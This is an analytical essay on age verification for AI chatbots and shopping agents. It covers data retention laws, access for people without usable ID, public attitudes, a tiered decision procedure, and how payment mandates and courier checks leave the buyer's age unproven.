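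Keeping scans seems to be common in the industry. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that Krebs has since found more than two dozen ID-checking companies that store them, often by default, and that businesses often have to pay extra to prevent this.

The stolen files also revealed what people had been doing, because many scans carried a date and time. The timestamp on privacy researcher Zach Edwards's scan matched a trip to Las Vegas, and the only place he was sure had scanned his licence on that trip was a cannabis dispensary. Nine of Krebs's friends and relatives found that their timestamps matched or nearly matched days when they had travelled. Most of these checks were made in person, but a chatbot provider that stored a scan each time a user unlocked an adult feature would create the same kind of record, alongside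 the user's conversations.

### Deletion duties and sellers' records

Many laws require companies to delete the evidence from an age check once the check is over, but alcohol sellers and gambling companies often have to keep it.

| Rule | What happens to the data |
|---|---|
| New York's chatbot law, fallback standard | The operator deletes what it collected immediately, unless another law requires it to keep the data |
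| Texas's law on sexual websites | The checker keeps no identifying information |
| Tennessee's law on material harmful to minors | The checker keeps "anonymized" data for at least seven years |
| Louisiana's rules on alcohol delivery | The business keeps delivery records for two or three years |
| New Jersey's online gambling rules | The casino keeps a file with a verified name, date of birth and address |

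One stored result cannot satisfy both kinds of rule. A chatbot provider that keeps only "over 21: yes" can easily comply with a deletion duty, but a New Jersey casino cannot open an account with that record alone. Keeping the name and birth date for the casino would break New York's standard.

New York's exception for data that other laws require a provider to keep does not solve the problem. No gambling law requires a provider that isn't a casino to keep age-check data. A provider with a gambling licence could keep the data under the exception, but the same standard would still let it use them only to decide whether the user is a minor. It would have to collect them again for the gambling account.

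Two separate records work better. The chatbot provider keeps the outcome of its check, such as "over 18", with the date and the method, and deletes the evidence. The casino or shop runs whatever check its own law requires and keeps its own file. The user has to prove herself twice, but a thief who breaks into the casino gets no chats, and one who breaks into the chatbot company gets no passports. (The deletion rule would make little sense if it covered the bare outcome too, since the provider would then have to repeat the check at every visit.)

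Alcohol causes less conflict than gambling because the record Louisiana wants comes from the delivery, and the chatbot provider has nothing to add to it.

Tennessee tries to preserve both evidence and privacy by requiring records with the identities removed. Liu and Scheffler criticise the statute's definition of anonymised data, and the records' value as evidence is also doubtful. An inspector could count how many checks a website ran but could not confirm that any particular visitor was an adult, because records detailed enough to confirm that would no longer be anonymous.

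### People without usable documents

Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID. The teenage figure covers too wide an age range to show how many 16- and 17-year-olds lack one, but a provider should expect that a large share of them do.

The effect of having no usable identity document depends on the age limit. A 17-year-old who cannot prove his age correctly gets the teen version of a chatbot when the limit is 18, but when the limit is 16 he loses access to something he may legally use. An 18-year-old without a document is worse off at a limit of 18, because a face scan strict enough to keep out 17-year-olds will nearly always stop her too. If a third of 18-year-olds had no usable document, nearly a third could pass neither the document check nor the face scan.

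Older adults without ID can prove their age more easily, since a 60-year-old whose licence has lapsed could still pass a facial age check. A provider that accepted only documents would shut her out without improving safety. Young adults without ID already have trouble buying alcohol in shops, so their exclusion there is mostly not new, but needing ID to have an open-ended conversation is.

A document can also fail because of where it was issued or what is printed on it. Lueks and colleagues say those likely to have trouble include foreign visitors, migrants, homeless people and EU citizens living in another member country. EFF adds the many Americans whose ID shows an old address. Such an ID could fail a gambling company's check, which compares the address with other records, even if the birth date is correct.

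Digital credentials widen some gaps in access. Liu and Scheffler note that users may need a compatible phone and an internet connection, and that recovering a credential after losing the phone can be complicated. Some disabled people cannot hold the pose that face scans require, and facial paralysis may make the age estimates less reliable.

Providers can offer a fallback, such as letting a visitor upload a foreign passport. Lueks and colleagues warn that this creates tiers of users. A German citizen with a digital wallet might prove her age without giving her name, while a tourist would have to upload a full passport scan to use the same feature, and someone with neither a wallet nor a passport could not use it.

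Of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 52 raised rights and access and 46 raised privacy, compared with 25 for accuracy, error and fairness. But they rarely identified who is responsible when a service wrongly excludes a child, or what the child can do about it.

### What people accept

More people say they support age checks than say they would take one. In surveys collected by Lueks and colleagues, 78% of British adults agreed in 2023 that pornography sites should check ages, and 71% of Americans favoured age verification for social media accounts. But two-thirds of Americans in another 2023 survey were uncomfortable with uploading a government ID to a social media company. In a 2025 Ipsos poll in Britain, only 37% said they would show proof of age to use social media, and 19% to use a dating app.

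People's comfort with age checks depends heavily on the method. In a 2024 Australian study, about two-thirds of adults were comfortable with showing an official ID card, 38% with a face scan or voice recording, and 16% with software that tracks their online activity to guess their age. Lueks and colleagues also write that the study found people more comfortable with face scans than with ID documents, which contradicts those figures, so the order of those two methods is uncertain. Activity tracking, which ChatGPT applies to most of its users, came last or close to last on either account.

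None of these surveys asked about chatbots, and people do not always do what they tell pollsters they will. Someone who would refuse to show a passport to a dating app might show it to a chatbot she uses for work every day. That would be weak evidence that she approved of the check, since refusing would mean losing the tool.

### A ranking of methods, and the case for credentials

In March 2026 Lueks and colleagues ranked the methods by weighing effectiveness against side effects:

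1. **Parental controls on the child's device.** These have few side effects, but they protect only children whose parents set them up.
2. **Checks on the user's own device.** The phone estimates her age from her face or reads the chip in her ID card, and tells the service only whether she is above the limit.
3. **Credentials in a digital wallet**, with zero-knowledge proofs or similarly strong protection against tracing.

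Lueks and colleagues advise against live checks by outside firms because of the tracking. They favor putting less strict methods first, mainly because determined teenagers can get around any method, for example by using a VPN to appear to be in another country or by asking an older friend to take the check. Stricter methods therefore add less protection than they seem to, while placing their full burden on every adult. The drawback they stress is that relying on devices gives Apple and Google more power.

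The ranking suits a chatbot's content settings better than its purchases. Parental controls don't stop a 19-year-old from ordering wine on her own phone, and a VPN doesn't help her much because the bottles have to arrive at a real address. Lueks and colleagues make an exception where criminal law bars minors from certain content, such as online pornography. They treat wallet credentials as the minimum there because the service needs proof that a check took place. By the same reasoning, a shop that would break the law by selling wine to a 20-year-old should start with the third method.

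Others think that modern credentials already remove most of the privacy loss. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, argues that the IDScan breach strengthens the case for credentials, because a shop that receives only "over 21" holds no licence scan that could be stolen. Liu and Scheffler also conclude that credentials can materially reduce the data a user exposes. The arithmetic supports this view, since a 50-year-old using an age credential would disclose 0.2 bits, instead of the 14.6 bits in her birth date plus her name and address.

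Credentials that prove a user's age address disclosure better than they address the other costs. They do not help people who cannot get one, and a shop that checks them still learns that its customer wanted wine. Users also have to trust software they cannot inspect. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) favours zero-knowledge proofs but describes a hypothetical provider that advertises them while secretly keeping a template of each user's face. Lueks and colleagues say that Google's version of these proofs relies on very recent and complex cryptography that other researchers have yet to verify.

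If age checks become cheaper and more private, they could also become more common. A wallet that proves age can prove nationality, gender or residence status in the same way, and Lueks and colleagues see no technical way to limit it to age. They want legislators to require protections by law, including measures that stop both issuers and websites from linking a person's checks and a ban on keeping data after the check. California, New York and Colorado let providers choose among several methods, so a company there can comply by using a private credential or by storing a file on the user that it promises to delete.

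## How a tiered check would run, from sign-up to a purchase by an AI agent

A tiered check requires little evidence of age at sign-up, and more only when a user wants something with a higher age limit or a stricter standard of proof. For each request, the chatbot either allows it, asks for a step-up check, hands the user over to a licensed seller, or refuses.

### The decision procedure

The software needs the user's request, her location, any proof of age the provider already holds, and the date of that proof. The provider maintains a table of rules, with a row for each function in each place. Each row gives the minimum age *m*, the kind of proof that is sufficient, and whether only a licensed business may complete the request.

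The provider can treat stored proof as a range. Suppose a check on date *d* showed that the user was at least *a* years old and younger than *b*. On a later date *t*, with *t* − *d* counted in years:

- she is old enough if **a + (t − d) ≥ m**
- she is too young if **b + (t − d) ≤ m**
- otherwise the proof does not settle the question.

A bare "over 18" has *a* = 18 and no *b*. If the provider holds a date of birth, the software simply calculates her age. The procedure then has six steps:

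1. Classify the request and find its row for the user's location.
2. If the provider bars the request at every age, as with a fake ID, refuse.
3. If the row has no minimum age, allow.
4. If only a licensed business may complete the request, refuse when the stored proof shows that the user is too young. Otherwise hand her over, without telling the seller that she is old enough.
5. For any other request, if the stored proof is of the required kind, allow when she is old enough and refuse when she is too young.
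6. If the proof is too weak or does not settle the question, ask for a step-up check, save the result with its date, and return to step 5. If she declines or her camera fails, keep the function closed but do not record her as a minor.

The order of the steps limits what the provider collects. A request for information ends at step 3, before the software checks the user's age. A purchase ends at step 4, so the provider never has to find out whether she is 21.

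### Five requests from a 19-year-old

The woman born on 12 March 2007 lives in New Jersey and is 19 on 5 December 2026. She typed her real birth date at sign-up, and nothing in her use of the account suggests she is a minor. Suppose the provider requires a document or digital credential before it allows romantic role-play, which OpenAI lists among the things ChatGPT may reduce for teenagers.

The user first asks for the role-play. The provider has only the date of birth she typed in, so the chatbot asks for a step-up check. She photographs her driving licence and takes a selfie, and the provider keeps the result, "over 18", with the date and method of the check. The chatbot then allows the role-play and will not ask for another check the next day. When she asks for a margarita recipe and how to parallel park, it answers both without an age check.

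When she tries to order wine, her "over 18" result does not show whether she is at least 21, so the chatbot opens the shop's checkout. The shop asks for proof that she is 21 and turns her down. A sports bet ends the same way, though the betting company would also need her identity and location.

Then she flies to London, where the age for alcohol and betting is 18.

| Request | In New Jersey | In London |
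|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play | Step-up check, then allowed | Allowed on the same proof |
| Margarita recipe | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wine order | Handed over; the shop refuses | Handed over; the shop can sell |
| Sports bet | Handed over; the operator refuses | Handed over; the operator can accept once it has verified her identity |
| Question about parking | Allowed | Allowed |

The chatbot treats the wine and the bet the same way in both places, and only the sellers' answers differ. A provider could therefore leave the drinking age out of its table and let shops apply it. If the provider had kept her birth date, it could have refused the New Jersey order itself and spared her a wasted visit, but it would then need the correct age limit for every place it serves.

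The age limit can depend on where an order is delivered. If she is in London and orders wine for a party at her parents' house in New Jersey, the limit is 21 because the wine is going to New Jersey.

### How strong the proof has to be

For more than 20 years, Germany has varied the strength of the proof of age it requires according to the material. According to Lueks and colleagues, providers may offer hardcore pornography and extreme violence only to closed groups of adults. In practice, they need an approved system that reliably identifies each person once and then authenticates them every time they return.

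For material rated 16 and over, German law accepts much less. A provider can show it late at night, label it for filter software, rely on parental controls, or run a light check that only has to make the user's age plausible, such as asking for an identity card number. Such a check is not enough for pornography. In 2007, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a pornography site could not admit users on the basis of an identity card number and a postcode, which a teenager can copy from a parent's card.

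A chatbot provider could adopt the German idea of authenticating users at each visit, which most chatbot laws leave out. It could also adopt the lighter level of checking for functions with a limit of 16, since many 16-year-olds have no identity document. Some 15-year-olds would get through, but that matters less for a memory setting than for sexual role-play.

Two technical standards help a provider write such rules down. Ma and colleagues explain that IEEE 2089.1, from an international engineering association, puts methods on a common scale of assurance, starting with the age a user states. ISO/IEC 27566-1 separates three roles. A policymaker defines the requirement, a service produces the check's result, and a relying party acts on it. In the procedure above, the table of rules belongs to the policymaker's role, the document check to the service's, and the six steps to the relying party's.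 If a 17-year-old gets into the adult role-play, the provider can use these roles to ask whether the rule, the check or the decision was at fault.

Face scans work far better for 50-year-olds than for 19-year-olds, so they have no single place on a scale of methods. It would be better if each row in the table set a maximum error rate for people just under the age limit and allowed any method that meets it.

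### Classifying requests and locating users

Users do not label their requests by activity. A user might begin with "help me plan a party", go on to cocktails, ask for a shopping list and finally tell the chatbot to buy everything on it. Only the last message asks for a purchase, and the software can recognise that request reliably because fulfilling it requires sending an order to a shop. The provider can apply the age rule in ordinary code that runs before the software sends any order.

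Role-play offers no such point. A detective story may turn into a romance over 50 messages, and the provider needs another piece of software to judge when it has. Suppose that software misses a share *q* of romantic role-play and the age check passes a share *f* of minors. If the two errors are independent, the share of minors' attempts that succeed is:

**1 − (1 − q)(1 − f)**

If the classifier's error rate (*q*) is 10% and the age check's (*f*) is 2%, both invented figures, 11.8% succeed. Halving the age check's error rate lowers that only to 10.9%, so a provider with these error rates would gain little from requiring passports. Halving the classifier's error rate lowers it to 6.9%.

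Shops can make classification easier by labelling their products, so that a chatbot doesn't have to guess from a product's name whether a box of liqueur chocolates is restricted. Brannon advises alcohol sellers to mark every restricted item in their product data, along with any shipping limits and the need for an adult's signature. Under *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, Google's guide for shops that want to sell through its AI checkout, a product is ineligible unless the shop marks it as eligible, and shops are not allowed to do this for items that require ID verification, such as alcohol and tobacco.

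Location is easier to establish for a purchase than for a conversation. An alcohol order needs a delivery address, and a betting company checks where its customer is. For a conversation, the provider usually has only the internet address, which a VPN can disguise. Lueks and colleagues note that moving a Google or Apple account to another country is much harder than switching on a VPN, so the account's country is a useful second clue. When the clues conflict, the provider can apply the strictest rule among the likely places. This has little effect on adults if the limits are all 18, as they are in the main chatbot laws, but New York's restrictions on flattery and personal opinions would then apply to people in other states.

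### Shared accounts and borrowed credentials

An age check establishes only the age of the person who takes it. Lueks and colleagues describe two ways to get around any method of checking. An adult can pass the check for a child, or set up an account as their own and let a child use it. Both work best when the provider checks once and stores the result, as a tiered check does so that users don't have to repeat it.

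They name continuous age prediction as the only approach that might detect a change of user. But OpenAI stops predicting a ChatGPT user's age once she has verified it. A provider could keep predicting age on verified accounts and ask for a new check when someone's habits change sharply. However, some people verify their age because they dislike that kind of monitoring, and they would still be monitored after sharing their passport to avoid it.

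A less intrusive option is to require the phone's own face or fingerprint check whenever someone opens an adult function. This would stop a boy who picks up his mother's unlocked phone, but not a child whose family shares a phone on purpose, because a phone can store more than one person's fingerprints. Apple's fingerprint reader, for example, stores up to five prints.

Borrowed digital credentials are harder to catch than borrowed documents. If a 16-year-old uploads her sister's licence, her selfie may not match the photo. With a digital credential, usually only the phone's lock ties the credential to its holder, so the sister can pass the check for anyone by unlocking her phone and approving the request. Strong privacy makes this sharing harder to detect. A provider would notice 40 accounts using one traceable credential, but with zero-knowledge proofs the same 40 checks look like 40 different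 adults. Wallet apps could cap the number of proofs they produce in a day, which would stop bulk sales but not occasional sharing.

### Birthdays and old proof

An "over 18" never becomes false, so the main reason to renew it is that somebody else may now be using the account.

The provider's record can lag behind a user's real age, though. The 19-year-old's "over 18" result dates from 5 December 2026, so under the formula it doesn't prove she is 21 until 5 December 2029. She turns 21 on 12 March 2028. For almost 21 months she could buy wine lawfully, but the record would not show it. If the provider itself checked for 21, she would have to give fresh proof during that time.

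Proof that someone is too young expires much faster. If her mobile licence returned "over 21: false" on 5 December, the formula counts her as too young that day and as unsettled from the next, since she might have turned 21 overnight. This does no harm at step 4 because the chatbot hands her over to the shop. At step 5, however, the provider could end up asking a 17-year-old who wants an adult feature for new proof every day. It should therefore ask again only when he requests the feature, and limit how often it asks so that it doesn't learn his birthday.

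The table of rules also needs the date each rule takes effect. Kentucky raised its betting age on 15 July 2026, so a 19-year-old who could bet the day before was no longer allowed to, even though her proof of age had not changed.

### When an agent does the buying

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December opened them to those paying $20. The same expansion brought them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, so one product now serves users in places with drinking ages of 18 and 21. Dots also look for ways to help before a user asks, so one might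 suggest buying wine if it noticed that the user had run out.

In November OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent make purchases. The agent pays without seeing the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a method such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The wallet was first available to American subscribers on the $100 plan who were at least 18, so a 19-year-old could qualify (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026).

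For now, OpenAI excludes age-restricted products from ChatGPT's shopping features. Its *Commerce policies* (2026) bars drinks above 0.5% alcohol and real-money gambling, and its *Get Started*, a guide for shops, prohibits age-restricted products in general. Outside those features, a Dot that can use a browser and a connected account might try to buy wine on a shop's own website, where the shop's checks would be the main safeguard.

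### What a payment mandate proves

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that shops and card companies could check such records. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present runs like this:

1. The shop draws up the checkout, with the items and the total, and signs it.
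2. The agent prepares two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers how she is paying. Each contains a fingerprint of the shop's checkout, **h = H(signed checkout)**, where *H* is a hash function of the kind that digital licences use.
3. A trusted screen shows the purchase to the user, and she signs. This screen has to run on ordinary fixed code, because a language model could misreport what it was showing her.
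4. The company that holds her payment details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a means of payment.
5. The shop recomputes the fingerprint. If anyone has changed one bottle to two, it no longer matches and the shop rejects the order. If it matches, the shop takes the payment and sends back a signed receipt.

If the user won't be present for the purchase, she first signs an "open" mandate containing the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price. The agent later picks a purchase and signs a "closed" mandate with its own key, and the shop checks that the purchase stays within every limit. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it cannot use one permission to buy twice.

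None of these steps involves a date of birth. If the 19-year-old signs a mandate for a case of wine, the sale is illegal in New Jersey, but every check still passes because her signature is genuine, the fingerprint matches and the price is within her limit.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, has the same gap. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, it links the user to a cryptographic key, often through her device's login check, and then records what she approved. The key can show that the same person approved two purchases, but not how old she is. Having a payment card does not establish her age either, since 19-year-olds in the US can hold debit cards and some hold credit cards.

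| Record | What it shows | What a wine shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint or face check on the phone | Someone enrolled on the phone approved | Her age |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The software is a legitimate agent | Who is using it, and her age |
| Checkout and Payment Mandates | The user approved this purchase, or limits that it meets | Her age |
| "Over 21" credential | The holder is 21 | Whether the holder placed this order |
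| Courier's ID check | The person at the door is 21 | Whether that person placed the order |

The shop needs a statement about the user's age from an issuer that knows her birth date. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so someone could add one for age. But a limit in a mandate is an instruction from the user to her agent, and a 19-year-old could sign one that reads "buy only if I am 21."

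The shop could link the two records. With a digital licence, the phone signs a number, which the shop could calculate from the fingerprint of the checkout and some random digits. The signature would then tie the proof of age to that order, so nobody could use it for another. This would still not catch a sister who approves the request as a favour. The FIDO Alliance is developing shared standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Kaushik sees a chance to reuse digital wallets and credential formats in them, which would make such a link easier to build.

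### What the shop and the courier still have to check

Brannon writes that alcohol sellers now need a record proving that the customer may legally buy and another proving that the agent followed her instructions. Many shops have neither. A checkbox for confirming that the visitor is 21 is weak evidence when a person ticks it, and weaker when an agent does, since the agent may not know the customer's age. Some agents order through a shop's software interface and never load the page with the checkbox. The shop's server therefore has to run the check when it accepts an order.

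The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which AP2 is compatible with, lets a shop stop an agent there. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the shop can mark an order as needing the buyer's own input and return a link. The agent's platform must then send the buyer to the shop's page, where she can show her licence or credential. Software can use this process to carry out the handover in step 4.

UCP also lets a platform pass on claims about what a buyer is eligible for, such as member prices. It treats these claims as unverified, and a shop that accepts one must confirm it before completing the sale. A chatbot could send "over 21" in this way, but the shop could not rely on it. A claim that the shop does not recognise must not block the checkout, and a platform may withdraw a claim before the sale. A wine shop whose rule was "reject a false claim of being 21" would therefore sell to someone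 whose agent made no claim. The shop's rule has to require proof of age for every wine sale, whether or not the agent makes a claim.

Some shops do not want agents. National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) reports that one large shopping site won a preliminary injunction against agents that entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without the site's. A chatbot that hands over a wine order should therefore give the user the link and let her finish the purchase herself. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper that tests how well shops' websites handle agents, reports that one large assistant returned to that arrangement for ordinary shopping in March 2026, when it scaled back checkout inside the chat.

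American contract law does not solve the age problem either. FPF's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that nearly every state has adopted a model law under which an agent's purchase can bind the user even if no human reviewed it, though the user may be able to cancel if she had no chance to prevent or correct an error. This helps decide who pays if the agent orders 12 bottles instead of one, but selling alcohol to a 19-year-old is still illegal, and the shop risks its licence whether or not she is bound to pay.

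The courier's check matters more when an agent places the order, because the buyer may have approved it days earlier or only approved a price limit. The person who opens the door may not know that wine is coming. Brannon recommends a carrier that checks ID, takes the recipient's signature, and returns the order to the shop if the check fails. An agent that chooses delivery slots could avoid some failed checks by asking the user when someone old enough will be home.

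### Three designs compared

A provider could avoid most of these steps by using fewer tiers. The table compares a single age check at 21 for the whole chatbot, a single check at 18 that leaves regulated transactions to licensed sellers, and a tiered check inside the chatbot at 16, 18 and 21.

| Design | Wrongful access | Wrongful exclusion | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate at 21 | Rare for under-18s; some 20-year-olds pass | Everyone aged 18 to 20, and teenagers who only want information | One answer from each user, but documents from many people in their twenties |
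| Gate at 18, sellers check the rest | For purchases, depends on each seller | Adults whom the check at 18 misjudges | One answer at the chatbot, and more at the sellers a user buys from |
| Full tiered check | Lowest for purchases, if the chatbot classifies and locates correctly | People who cannot prove that they are 16 or 18 | Up to three answers, each linked to something the user wanted |

The gate at 21 is simple. The provider doesn't have to classify requests or track state laws, because anyone who gets in meets every minimum age discussed here. It also protects minors well, because a good face scan strict enough for a limit of 21 would pass very few 17-year-olds. It may be the best choice for a distillery's own chatbot.

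A gate at 21 would shut too many people out of a general assistant. If a chatbot's users were spread evenly over ages 13 to 30, it would exclude 23% of the adults, those aged 18 to 20. They couldn't ask the chatbot about a ballot measure even though they are old enough to vote on it. A betting company would also still need the customer's name, and a courier would still need to compare the customer's face with an ID.

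The gate at 18 fits the chatbot laws, age signals and credentials built around that age. Alcohol sellers and betting companies already have to check their own customers' ages, so the chatbot provider doesn't need to hold proof of who is 21 or keep a list of drinking ages. OpenAI and Google already come close to this design, except that they don't allow alcohol sales through their own checkouts.

A careless seller can undermine the tiered check. If a shop relies on a tick-box and uses a courier who never asks for ID, the 19-year-old's agent can complete the order. The provider could reduce that risk by sending orders only to shops that require a document or credential, which would be easier than checking that every user is at least 21. The check at 18 also doesn't distinguish a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old, unless the provider adds an age signal or a light check at 16.

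The strongest argument for the full tiered check is that it catches underage buyers whom sellers miss. Suppose a careless shop would sell to 20% of the 20-year-olds who try to buy, and the chatbot's own check would pass 5%. If the errors were independent, only 1% would get through both. They would not be fully independent, since a borrowed licence that passes one check will probably pass the other. A full check can also give 16- and 17-year-olds the functions they are entitled to, and it can stop the agent from filling a basket for an order that would be refused. If shops accepted the chatbot's proof, a user who buys from ten of them would show her licence once, and one company would have to protect it instead of ten.

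That last benefit depends on the law. Under rules like New Jersey's for casinos and New York's for chatbots, the user would prove her age to the chatbot and then again to the seller. The chatbot company would also gain a record of her interest in alcohol or betting to store with her conversations. The extra check makes most sense for a company that sells the wine itself, because it can't leave the check to another seller.
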